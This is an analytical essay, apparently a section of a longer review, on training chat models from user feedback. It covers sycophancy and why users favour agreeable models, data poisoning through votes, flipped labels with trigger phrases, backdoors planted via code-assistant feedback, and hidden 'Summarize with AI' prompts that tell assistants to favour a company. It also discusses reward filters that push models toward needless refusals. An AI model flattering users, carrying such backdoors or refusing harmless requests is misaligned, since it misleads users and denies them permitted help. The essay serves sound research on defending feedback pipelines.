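If an adult enjoys being agreed with and honestly says so, a developer who discards that feedback is deciding what is good for someone who didn't ask. Defining a genuine preference as what the user would want "on reflection" makes this easier to excuse, because the developer can always claim that a wiser user would agree.

Some evidence supports the objection. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic model got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it had tried the alternatives, so they knew what they were choosing between. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to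 say it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is a real benefit, and it isn't obvious that a developer should take it away.

The objection is weakest when the approval rests on a false belief. The user who thanked the model for a booking that didn't exist wanted a ticket, so checking for one and marking the answer as bad if there is none respects that wish. Outcome checks like this don't override anyone's values, but they work only where there is an outcome to check, which rules out most advice about relationships or life decisions.

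For those conversations, the developer can ask the same user again later. Someone who regretted sending their partner a message that Claude drafted would probably rate the draft differently a week later. The user is still the judge, but knows more. OpenAI moved in this direction after the GPT-4o episode, when it promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

Asking users later has problems too. Few people will reply to a survey about last week's chat, and those who do may be unusual. If the model talked a user into a false belief, the user may still hold it and approve of the answer as much as before. A company may be tempted to measure long-term satisfaction by whether people keep coming back, which is conversation length measured over a longer period. Replacing users with an automated judge doesn't remove the problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues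 had a language model write grading rules for "social harmony", the rules rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

The assistant can respect this user's choice by being as warm as they like in this conversation. But training a general model on their approval also changes the answers given to people who never expressed that wish, including the 45% in the experiment who chose one of the other two models. Some of the harm also falls on people outside the conversation, such as the friend whom the user treated badly, and protecting them isn't paternalism.

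A user may have tried the alternatives, know the risks and still want agreement a month later. This preference is genuine by the definition used here, but it is also a taste, so it belongs in that user's settings and not in the general model. OpenAI proposed something similar when it said that users would be able to choose among several default personalities. Such a deliberate choice is much better evidence of what someone wants than a thumbs-up after a flattering answer, though it still doesn't require the model to confirm false claims.

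## Feedback given to steer the model

Some users write feedback to steer the model, and would have written the same message even if they had thought the opposite of its answer. The users in the last section, by contrast, meant what they wrote, even when their approval misled the developer.

Feedback is strategic when the user gives it to steer the model, however much or little it harms training. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had a small model train itself every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. In one test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had done their task, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures that a customer had thanked it for. Those thank-yous ruined the training data, but they weren't strategic, because the customers were only being polite.

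Some strategic users want to change the next answer in their own conversation. Others want to change what the model learns, so that it answers other people differently after an update. Only the second group needs to believe that the provider trains on conversations, and they usually have to send a lot of feedback.

### Steering the next answer

Users can praise a harmful answer to get more of it. Liu and colleagues took three sets of 1,000 user messages from each of the two public logs: messages whose answers had drawn praise, messages whose answers had drawn complaints, and random messages. They scored them with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. In both logs, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The team read the messages and found that users tended to praise the model when it had not refused an improper request. Many of the prompts that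 led to praise in LMSYS-Chat-1M were low-quality jailbreak attempts, and the paper reproduces one such conversation.

The difference in toxicity is small and concerns the wording of requests, not users' motives or the harm in the answers. Some of the toxic prompts in WildChat may have been requests for violent or sexual fiction, since the prompts that led to praise there scored high on creativity. Liu and colleagues don't report what share of the praise came from jailbreak attempts.

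The log doesn't show which of these users were sincere, but their sincerity doesn't matter for training. Either way, a developer who rewards every praised answer will reward some that the model should have refused.

The people in this group all want the model to comply, so their praise pushes it in the same direction, much as an organised campaign would. This can happen even if none of them intends to affect training or knows about the others. Because they share the same bias, collecting more data won't average it out.

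False claims of error are another way to change the next answer. A user who dislikes a correct answer may insist that it is wrong until the model gives in. Another may bluff, to see whether the model will stand by what it said. Suppose the model answers that 7 × 8 is 56 and the user replies, "No, it's 54." A developer who keeps only the polarity will mark a correct answer as bad. A developer who has a model rewrite the answer in light of the complaint may end up training on 54. (Self-distillation, as mentioned earlier, can't tell such messages from honest ones either.)

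Bluffs may be common in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many visitors came to test models, but the categories that Don-Yehiya's and Liu's teams used don't separate a bluff from a real correction. A developer can easily check a claim about arithmetic, but has nothing to check against when a user falsely claims that an answer is "too cautious" or "not what my doctor said".

### Steering what the model learns

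An attacker who plants data to change a trained model is poisoning it. Developers have tended to consider users' votes a low risk because each person casts only a small share of them, and the model, not the user, writes the answers.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only type prompts and vote answers up or down, so the model has to produce the false claim before the attacker can vote for it. The team simulated this user's votes, mixed them with ordinary preference data and trained an open model, Zephyr-7B, with KTO. In the standard setup, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker.

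The votes had a large effect when the trained model had to choose between two given answers. With the more effective of two variants, it chose a false description of an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model also came to prefer code that skips a security check, and wrote such code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who ran only a routine benchmark would not have noticed these effects.

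When asked open-ended questions about facts, however, such as what the invented animal was or how the stock market was doing, the model answered as it would have before the attack. That held for training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them came from the attacker. False claims appeared only when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and then in 16% of answers. The researchers suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model already does sometimes, such as writing careless code, than to replace facts it has learned.

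In their most worrying result, from the financial news test, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. The attack's success depended much more on the number of malicious examples than on their share of the data, probably because the ordinary examples were about other subjects and didn't counter the false claim. As in the earlier calculation about targeted complaints, the easiest subjects to distort are those that few other people ask about.

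The effect was much weaker with DPO. The model picked the poisoned option in about 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave poisoned answers to 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but the figures don't support that. The weaker effect is still little help to developers who train on chat logs. The reason to use KTO there is that logs seldom contain the pairs DPO needs.

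The study is good evidence that votes can shift a small model between outputs it was already reasonably likely to produce, including in the code it writes for everyone, but weak evidence that they can plant a new belief that surfaces in ordinary conversation. The study also assumes a single user. Real users didn't cast the votes, and an account that cast hundreds of them on one obscure subject would be fairly easy to spot. The researchers trained only open models on the votes. With GPT-5, a commercial model, they tested only whether an attacker's prompts could get it to produce the planted claims, which it did 43% of the time. They add that commercial systems may have safeguards.

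A much-quoted lower figure, 0.5% of labels, comes from a different threat. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, reversed some labels in a fixed set of 42,537 comparisons so that the more harmful answer counted as better, then trained three 7-billion-parameter models on the set with DPO. Reversing that many, about 212, was enough to get harmful answers, but only if the attacker also added a trigger phrase to those prompts and used a copy of the model trained on the clean data to pick the most influential comparisons. These selections barely carried over between models, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with those of the other two.

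Without the trigger, the attack needed far more data. Reversing a well-chosen 25% of the labels did about as much damage as reversing a random 50%. A user who only votes dishonestly has neither the trigger nor the inside knowledge, so the 0.5% figure is little help in estimating the risk from users' feedback.

### When users supply the text

Besides voting, users of code assistants accept, dismiss or edit suggestions, and the provider may keep the edited versions. In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) studied how an attacker could exploit this feedback, assuming the attacker opens several automated accounts and agrees to share data. They list seven parts of a code assistant that can reuse feedback, including the filter on incoming requests, the store of past examples and the model itself.

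The team attacked two assistants they had rebuilt from published designs. One adds examples from earlier users' feedback to its prompts, so planted feedback can affect other users without any training. After the attack, it began to suggest code that ran remote commands or opened malicious addresses. The other keeps training on its users' code. A small number of planted samples gave it a backdoor, and its suggestions then included security holes, advertisements and malicious software libraries. The existing defences the team examined didn't work. Some real systems discard code with syntax errors, or feedback in which the user heavily changed the suggestion, but malicious code can pass both filters because it can be short and syntactically correct.

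None of the three studies used follow-up messages. Hillel's results are about votes, Pathmanathan's about labels on pairs of answers, and Sun's about accepted and edited code. How far these results apply to follow-up messages depends on how the developer uses the messages. If the developer reduces each message to a good or bad label, it amounts to a vote, and Hillel's results are the closest guide. If a model rewrites the answer to satisfy the message, the user can influence the wording of the training example. For instance, writing "The correct answer is X" may put X directly into the data, which a thumbs-down can't do. The user still has less control than someone who edits code, because the rewriting model may reject or correct the claim. It seems reasonable to expect the risk to fall between that of votes and that of code edits, but none of these teams measured it.

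### Evidence of real campaigns

Hillel, Pathmanathan and Sun all attacked systems they had set up themselves, and none reports a real campaign against the training feedback of a current chat model. The evidence from outside the lab is about other kinds of systems.

The closest case in chat is Tay, a chatbot meant to improve by talking to people, which Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, a coordinated attack had it posting offensive messages within a day. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) says that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and blames trolls. Tay shows that people will organise to corrupt a chatbot for fun. But they did it by feeding it things to say rather than by judging its answers, and developers no longer let a model learn from the public hour by hour without checks.

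People have abused feedback on other systems. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes "feedback weaponization" against the classifiers that websites use to find abusive content. Attackers report acceptable material, such as a competitor's or an enemy's, as abusive so that the system learns to block it.

Companies also have a commercial motive to bias assistants. Microsoft security researchers found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When someone clicked, the prompt instructed their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. These prompts go into one user's saved memory and leave the model unchanged, but companies that try to influence individual users' assistants would presumably like to influence everyone's.

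Outsiders would struggle to detect a well-run campaign to steer a model through feedback, because each message would look ordinary and providers seldom publish the feedback they receive. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Dishonest feedback can steer a model even when most people giving feedback are honest. Whether someone can gain by lying depends on how the developer combines what people report. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that when annotators really disagree, training a reward model means aggregating their preferences, as an election does, and not only estimating a hidden truth. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that annotators who understand the aggregation rule may have reasons to game it, so anyone who collects feedback also creates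 incentives for the people who give it.

Suppose five users want answers of 200, 400, 500, 600 and 800 words, and a developer sets the length to the mean of what they report. If they all report honestly, answers will be 500 words long. The user who wants 800 can get closer to that length by claiming to want 1,300, which raises the mean to 600. Claiming 2,300 would raise it to exactly 800, and the user who wants 200 would then get answers four times as long as they want.

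If the developer instead uses the median, the middle value once the reports are in order, honest reports again give 5. If the last user claims 13, or 1,000, the median is still 5. This user can change the result only by claiming less than 5, which makes the answers shorter. Similarly, the user who wants 2 can only make the answers longer, and the user who wants 5 already has it. Economists call a rule like this strategyproof because nobody gains by misreporting, whatever the others report.

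This works because length is a single scale and each user likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite length. Users can't move the median by exaggerating how far their favourite is from it, but a large real distance doesn't move it either. If three users want 1 and two want 9, the median is 1 and the two get nothing of what they asked for, while the mean would be 4.2.

### An impossibility result and a way round it

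*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to training language models. In its setup, k people, called labelers, each compare n pairs of answers. The developer wants the policy that satisfies the labelers most on average. Each labeler wants the policy that suits them best, and may misreport their preferences to get it.

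Existing methods reward labelers for misreporting their preferences. One of the paper's examples has two labelers and two possible answers. The first labeler cares only about the first feature of an answer, and the second labeler cares only about the second feature. Answer A scores ½ on both features. Answer B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both labelers are honest, a method that maximises average satisfaction picks A, and each gets ½. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature, the method picks B, which gives the first labeler ¾ and the second nothing.

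Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic labeler can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by feigning strong views on a feature that nobody, including the labeler, cares about. They also note that standard RLHF combines preferences much like a Borda count, an election in which each voter ranks the options and higher places earn more points. In such an election, a voter can help their favorite by ranking a strong rival last, whatever they really think of it.

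A perfectly strategyproof method has a high price, however. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, any such method must in the worst case lose at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

of satisfaction compared with the best policy, on a scale where the best policy can reach 1. Put as a ratio, it can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best attainable average. With five labelers that is 20%, and with a hundred it is 1%. More data doesn't help, since the result holds even if the developer knows every labeler's reported preferences exactly.

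The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections. Under this theorem, if voters may rank the options in any order, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or choose only between two fixed options. Following one labeler may fail the other k − 1, and choosing between two fixed answers gives a poor result when everybody dislikes both.

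This is a worst case, and most groups of users have more in common than that. The theorem also assumes that users could have any ranking. If the developer can rule out some rankings, a strategyproof rule can do well. The length example relied on this, because someone who wants 800 words and likes an answer less the further its length is from 800 won't prefer 200 words to 500.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use this gap to build a method based on the median. It fits a separate reward function to each labeler's comparisons, described by a list of weights $\theta_i$ on known features of the answers. Because these weights are only estimates, the method keeps a set $C_i$ of all the weights that fit labeler i's data reasonably well. It then takes the median across labelers, feature by feature, for every combination of plausible weights:

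$$\mathscr{C} = \{\operatorname{med}(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k) : \theta_i \in C_i\}.$$

Finally it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights in that set:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\theta \in \mathscr{C}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\langle \theta, \phi(s,\pi(s)) \rangle\big].$$

Here s is a prompt drawn from those the model will face, φ lists the features of the policy's answer, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Assuming the worst case within the set keeps the developer from relying on weights that the data barely support.

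The method is only approximately strategyproof. A labeler may still gain a little from lying, because estimation errors can shift the median. With d features, the possible gain shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons from a labeler halve it. The constant depends on how well that labeler's comparisons cover everything the model might do. When the labelers are honest, the policy falls short of the best one by at most roughly

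$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n},$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for coverage. The first term is the price of using a median instead of an average, and it falls as more labelers join. The second comes from having to estimate everyone's preferences separately.

The guarantees assume that each labeler's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can set every feature independently of the others. They also assume that the labelers are a fixed, known group who represent the population, and that each supplies enough comparisons. The labelers also judge pairs that somebody else has chosen, whereas Hillel's attacker chose the prompts. The main paper proves its results but does not test the method on a language model.

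### What breaks down in open chat

A company that employs a hundred annotators can come close to meeting some of these conditions, because it knows who they are, gives each of them the same number of comparisons and decides what they see. A public chat service meets almost none of the conditions.

The easiest way to manipulate a median is to open more accounts. If the user who wants 8 in the five-user example opens two more accounts that also report 8, the reports become 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 8 and 8, and the median moves from 5 to 6. With four extra accounts, it moves to 8. Each report is honest about what the user wants, but the extra accounts misrepresent how many people want it. The proof doesn't cover this because it takes the number of labelers as given.

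In chat, repeated feedback matters more than exaggerated feedback. A thumbs-down counts the same however strongly a user feels or pretends to feel, but the user can press it more often and from more accounts. Hillel's results suggest that the number of malicious examples is what matters.

The developer also doesn't know how many people the feedback represents, or who they are. Someone who argues with the model every day sends far more messages than someone who leaves quietly, and several people may share one IP address. Even if everyone were honest, estimating each person's preferences separately would be hard because there is so little feedback per person. WildChat has about eight follow-up messages per IP address. If between a fifth and two fifths of them contain feedback, each address provides two or three usable pieces of feedback.

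Ignoring constants, the method's upper bound on the error is $k\sqrt{d/n}$. For a thousand labelers and only ten features, this falls below 1 only after each labeler has made ten million comparisons. The bound may be far too pessimistic, so the method could do better in practice, but the bound gives no useful guarantee for a log with three pieces of feedback per person.

The last difficulty is that preferences about answers have many dimensions, and these compete. The assumption that a developer can set each feature independently makes the problem easy, because every feature then becomes its own small vote. Real answers have limited room. Suppose there is space for either an example or a list of warnings, and three users value them as follows (the numbers are invented):

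| | Value of an example | Value of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 |
| Carla, honestly | 6 | 7 |
| Median | 5 | 4 |
| Carla, if she claims not to care about examples | 0 | 7 |
| Median after her claim | 3 | 4 |

When users report honestly, the example has the higher median and gets the space. Carla would rather have the warnings. If she claims that examples are worth nothing to her, their median drops to 3 and the warnings get the space instead. Using the median was safe when users were choosing only length, but it rewards lying when two features compete for the same space. Accuracy and simplicity compete in much the same way, as do caution and directness.

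*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends other defences. A developer could replace averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate, such as one that picks the answer that beats every other in head-to-head votes, if one exists. They could also model the different groups of users explicitly, so that there is no single average for an attacker to shift, or ask for richer feedback than a choice between two answers. These changes may make manipulation harder, but by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no reasonable rule for choosing among three or more answers can prevent it entirely if people may rank the answers in any order. Every such rule also counts voters, so it works only if the developer can tell ten people from one person with ten accounts.

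## Filtering messages before training

A developer who can't tell users apart can still examine each follow-up message on its own and train only on those that look like real, justified feedback. In practice, a language model does this filtering. It can remove new requests and vague remarks, but it has much less evidence for identifying mistaken or dishonest complaints.

### Turning complaints into preference pairs

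In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) filtered WildChat with two lists of nine signs each, one for satisfaction (thanks, praise, following the model's advice) and one for dissatisfaction (asking for a revision, correcting a fact, objecting to the style). They adapted both lists from earlier research, which had used GPT-4 to derive such signs from conversations with thumbs ratings. GPT-4o then labelled the messages in the 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange. Of 628,467 messages, it marked 27,711 as dissatisfied and 8,186 as satisfied.

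Four people labelled 50 conversations by hand to check GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o had found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages, but 83% of the messages it marked as dissatisfied were marked correctly, and its overall accuracy was 82%. These figures imply that it marked about 17% of the messages in this sample as dissatisfied, compared with only 4.4% in the full log, so the sample may not be typical.

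Half of the dissatisfaction the annotators found was "revision", which includes any request to change the answer. The vegan pasta recipe would fall in this category. Another 5% was "unrealistic expectation", where the user won't accept a model's limits. By that definition, the user is at fault, but the method still treats the answer as bad.

To build a preference pair, the team had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted. For the complaint about water, the summary might be "the user wants only YES or NO". GPT-4o then answered the original request again with this summary in its instructions. The new answer became the preferred one and the original the rejected one. Because some users want harmful content, the team also told the model that "The response should be safe", and used OpenAI's moderation tool to remove some conversations. This produced 20,281 pairs. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate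 that WildFeedback keeps about 3% of WildChat's conversations, but most of WildChat consists of single exchanges, which have no follow-up message to filter.

In a second version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without it. Smaller models often failed to follow the summary, so the team had GPT-4o compare each pair, using the user's wishes as a checklist, and dropped the pairs in which it chose the answer written without the summary. About half the pairs remained. Without the checklist, GPT-4o often chose the answer written without the summary, much as the judge in Don-Yehiya's 2026 study later did.

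The researchers trained three chat models on these pairs, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4o picked the better answer without involving users. The scores are win rates in per cent, with those for AlpacaEval 2 corrected for length.

| Model | Who wrote the preferred answers | AlpacaEval 2: before | UltraFeedback | WildFeedback | Arena-Hard: before | UltraFeedback | WildFeedback |
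|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | GPT-4o | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 | 15.4 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| | Phi 3 | 24.3 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3 | GPT-4o | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 20.6 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| | Llama 3 | 22.9 | 28.8 | 30.1 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 2 | GPT-4o | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 | 24.9 | 27.6 | 27.9 |
| | Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 38.3 | 42.6 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 36.1 |

Training on either dataset produced most of the improvement. WildFeedback's advantage over UltraFeedback averages about two points on each benchmark. Even that may not come from the complaints, because WildFeedback's requests are also longer and come from real conversations. Shi and colleagues did not train on new answers that were written to the same requests without using the user's feedback. Liu's feedback-informed answers did badly on WildBench when compared with answers of that kind.

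The researchers also tested the models on 540 held-out requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8% of the time. When GPT-4o was also given the user's preferences, the win rate rose to 50.8%. To keep unusual preferences out of this test, the researchers sorted requests and preferences into 70 groups and took the ten most typical preferences from each. This is a practical way to count how many people share a preference, but they used it only for the test set, so individual preferences remained in the training data.

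Kleine Buening and colleagues provide a cleaner test of whether the selection helps. They trained Qwen3-8B with self-distillation, once on 14,000 filtered conversations from WildFeedback and once on 14,000 random ones from WildChat. Training on the filtered set improved all five benchmark scores, while training on the random set improved three and slightly lowered the other two. On difficult maths and coding requests, the score rose from 14.0 to 15.5 with the filtered set and fell to 13.4 with the random set. The filtered set gave higher scores than the random set on every benchmark, by 0.5 to 2.2 points, but these results come from one model.

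*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes a stricter filter, which keeps feedback only if a model can turn it into explicit rules. If a user complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical and ignores the social impact, the rules would be to use an accessible style and to stress real-world effects. The model then revises the answer to fit the rules. The filter seems likely to remove bare complaints such as "that's wrong", although even those usually helped a model find the error in the experiments with planted errors.

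### Grading satisfaction

The filter that Peng and colleagues built for WildReward has more steps, and its output is a reward model instead of a set of preference pairs. It begins with gpt-oss-120b sorting each follow-up message into one of five levels:

| Level | Example from the instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
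| Neutral or unclear | "What is the formula for X?" | none |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The scores partly reflect how people complain. A user who snaps "This is wrong" over a typo gives the answer a 1, while one who politely reports a dangerous dosage error gives it a 2.

A message counts as neutral unless it contains strong evidence of the user's attitude. This should keep most new requests from being mislabeled as praise or complaints. But when a message is unclear, gpt-oss-120b may rate the answer itself rather than the user's reaction to it, and it can then label a poor answer as explicitly rejected when the user didn't reject it.

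Next, the team looked for approval among the neutral cases. They reasoned that a user who clearly approves of one answer probably also liked the answers just before and after it on the same topic. They therefore relabelled a neutral case as positive if its request closely resembled a request at most two turns away whose answer got a positive reaction. To measure resemblance, they used a small language model to turn each request into a list of numbers and compared the lists, with a similarity cut-off of 0.6. This added 12,310 positive cases, a 29% increase.

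The researchers checked 20 of these cases and found that 90% supported the idea, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. The rule can also make a predictable mistake when someone rephrases a request. For example, a user might ask how to sort a list, get a useless answer, ask again more precisely and then say thanks. The thanks is for the second answer, but the first can get the credit too because the two requests are so similar.

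The third step deals with users who complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request. The team had gpt-oss-120b reread the negative cases and decide whether the model had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. This corrected 572 labels. Finally, they discarded everything still neutral, which left about 186,000 answers scored from 1 to 4.

This filter may let through fewer complaints about personal taste than other filters do. For a later test, two of the researchers read about 1,000 new cases, roughly half of them negative, and removed complaints that reflected only a preference. That left 948 cases, so they rejected about one complaint in ten. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by contrast, found that about half of complaints held no lesson for other users. The gap may be due to Peng's definition of a correction, which requires that the answer failed to follow the original instruction.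 A complaint from a user who only later mentions being vegan shouldn't meet that definition. The two teams may also have judged taste differently.

### From levels to a reward

A conventional reward model learns from pairs of answers, but this data has one score per answer. Peng and colleagues therefore used ordinal regression, which treats the scores as an order. For each answer, the model estimates three probabilities: that the score is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Let ℓ be the answer's actual score and $p_k$ the estimated probability that it exceeds k. The training loss is

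$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(\ell>k)\,\log p_k + \big(1-\mathbb{1}(\ell>k)\big)\log(1-p_k)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\ell>k)$ is 1 if the score exceeds k and 0 otherwise. To turn the probabilities into a reward, one adds them up:

$$R(x,y) = 1 + p_1 + p_2 + p_3.$$

Suppose the model gives an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of scoring above 1, 2 and 3. Its reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.7. This is also the expected score, because the probabilities imply a 10% chance of a 1, 30% of a 2, 40% of a 3 and 20% of a 4. If the user's reaction was a 3, the loss is −(log 0.9 + log 0.6 + log 0.8), or about 0.84. If it was a 2, the loss is about 1.24, and training lowers the estimated probabilities of exceeding 2 and 3.

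The reward increases by the same amount from rejection to correction as from correction to approval, although the loss doesn't require the steps between scores to be equal.

### How well the reward model works

The team trained two versions of WildReward, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with eight conventional reward models. Here is the larger version's accuracy next to the best conventional model's on each test:

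| Test | WildReward-8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward leads on two tests that reward choosing a correct answer over an attractive wrong one. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that turn out to be false. That's plausible, but the labelling model's judgements may also have contributed. WildReward also starts from Qwen3, a newer model than most of its rivals use, and the team didn't train Qwen3 on ordinary preference pairs for comparison. WildReward ranks in the middle on human preferences, where one might expect data from users to help most.

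The gap between the reward model's two scores is a good indicator of its reliability. The scores differed by more than 0.2 on half of the RM-Bench pairs, and on those pairs the model picked the right answer 87% of the time. A developer could use the model for such pairs and send the rest to people or a stronger model.

The team tested whether WildReward could improve a chat model by using it to train Llama-3.1-8B. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, and the team paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for DPO. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. With ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, it rose to 60.4. When the team collected the answers before training instead, the average with WildReward reached only 58.6, so generating answers during training mattered more than the choice of reward model. These results show that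 labels from the log can produce a useful reward model, but they don't show what each step of the filter contributed.

### Complaints about justified refusals

The team tested two of the steps separately by retraining the 4-billion-parameter model without them. These are the results on RM-Bench's normal setting, in per cent:

| Training data | Chat | Maths | Code | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
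|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 79.3 | 75.6 | 65.8 | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without recovered approval | 77.3 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Without the refusal check | 80.0 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Without either | 77.0 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 39.7 | 95.5 |

The last two columns show how often the reward model gave the higher score to the right kind of answer, whether a refusal or a helpful reply. Without the refusal check, its accuracy on harmful requests fell by 62 points. The check corrected only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data.

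Such a small number of labels probably mattered because they made up much of the evidence about refusals. Models in WildChat rarely refuse, and users rarely thank them when they do. Refusals also resemble each other ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), so a reward model can learn to give them all a similar score. Suppose the data contain 1,000 refusals, of which 950 drew complaints, 572 of them unjustified (the 1,000 and the 950 are invented). The correction then lowers the share of refusals that count as bad from 95% to 38%. The other 185,000 answers do little to offset this change because they are not refusals.

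If correcting a few hundred labels can change how a reward model treats a whole type of answer, an attacker may be able to do the same by planting a few hundred false ones. Hillel's experiment with false financial news was consistent with this.

The check also made the reward model less accurate on harmless requests. It scored the helpful answer higher 97.0% of the time without the check and 72.0% with it. A chat model trained on the second version would learn to refuse more reasonable requests. Averaged over both columns, the check still raises accuracy from 63% to 81%. But Peng and colleagues don't discuss the drop on harmless requests, and a developer might not accept it, since someone who runs a service for nurses or security researchers may worry about needless refusals as much as harmful answers.

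Adding the recovered approval also affects these columns, but the pattern is hard to explain. It raised accuracy on harmful requests by 22 points with the refusal check and lowered it by 11 points without the check. The paper gives one result for each version, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of this.

Shi and colleagues handle refusals differently, leaving the complaint in the data but requiring the new answer to be safe. If GPT-4o refuses again, the pair contains two refusals and may teach the model only to refuse in a different tone. Their approach seems safer than marking refusals as bad in general, but they acknowledge that it is "not foolproof" and report no separate test of it.

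### More users for the same amount of data

Peng and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size, one drawn from ten times as many users as the other. The reward model trained on more users did better at every size they tried. A filter that accepts every well-phrased complaint can still produce a poor dataset if a few people wrote most of them.

One reason may be that individual tastes and habits partly cancel out across many people. Another may be that more users ask about more subjects, which would help even if everyone had identical tastes. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. It also measured accuracy only on RM-Bench, so we don't know whether the additional users got answers that suited them better. Still, taking fewer messages from each user has little downside when a log is large.

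### Comparing words with behaviour

Another way to check a message is to look at what the user did while reading the answer. For example, a user who writes "make it shorter" may only have skimmed the text, and a record of how far they scrolled might show this.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such records reveal. Paid online workers picked a topic from Wikipedia and asked at least three questions about it. In the most relevant part of the study, two language models answered side by side, and the worker chose the better answer each time. Meanwhile, the website recorded the mouse position about ten times a second and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. After removing careless workers and poor recordings, the team had data from 59 people.

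Reward models predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time from the text alone, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. Mouse data helped more than gaze data. Accuracy was 63% without gaze data and 61% without mouse data. When answers are long, people have to scroll to read them, so the mouse follows their eyes fairly closely.

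The 64% accuracy is probably too high because the team selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the choices later used to test the model. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%, and the gain from behaviour was about five points instead of nine. This estimate is based on only 695 comparisons.

Chang and colleagues also used the predicted choices to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1 mini grade the answers from 1 to 10. Predictions from text improved the average grade by 0.12 points, and predictions that also used mouse data improved it by 0.35. With gaze data added, the gain was only 0.19, although these predictions were the most accurate. They suspect that the prediction model had learned noise in the gaze data.

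None of this tests whether behaviour can expose unreliable follow-up messages. The workers gave ratings, and the team used behaviour to predict them. To use behaviour as a check, a developer would first need to show that complaints from users who had barely scrolled are wrong more often. They may not be, because a user can see at a glance that an answer is in the wrong language. A long reading time can indicate confusion as easily as interest, and a saboteur can scroll normally.

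Collecting this data also raises privacy concerns. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Mouse data is more tempting to collect because a website can record it without asking for camera access. It seems hard to justify tracking everyone's reading to gain a few points in accuracy.

### What the filter can't know

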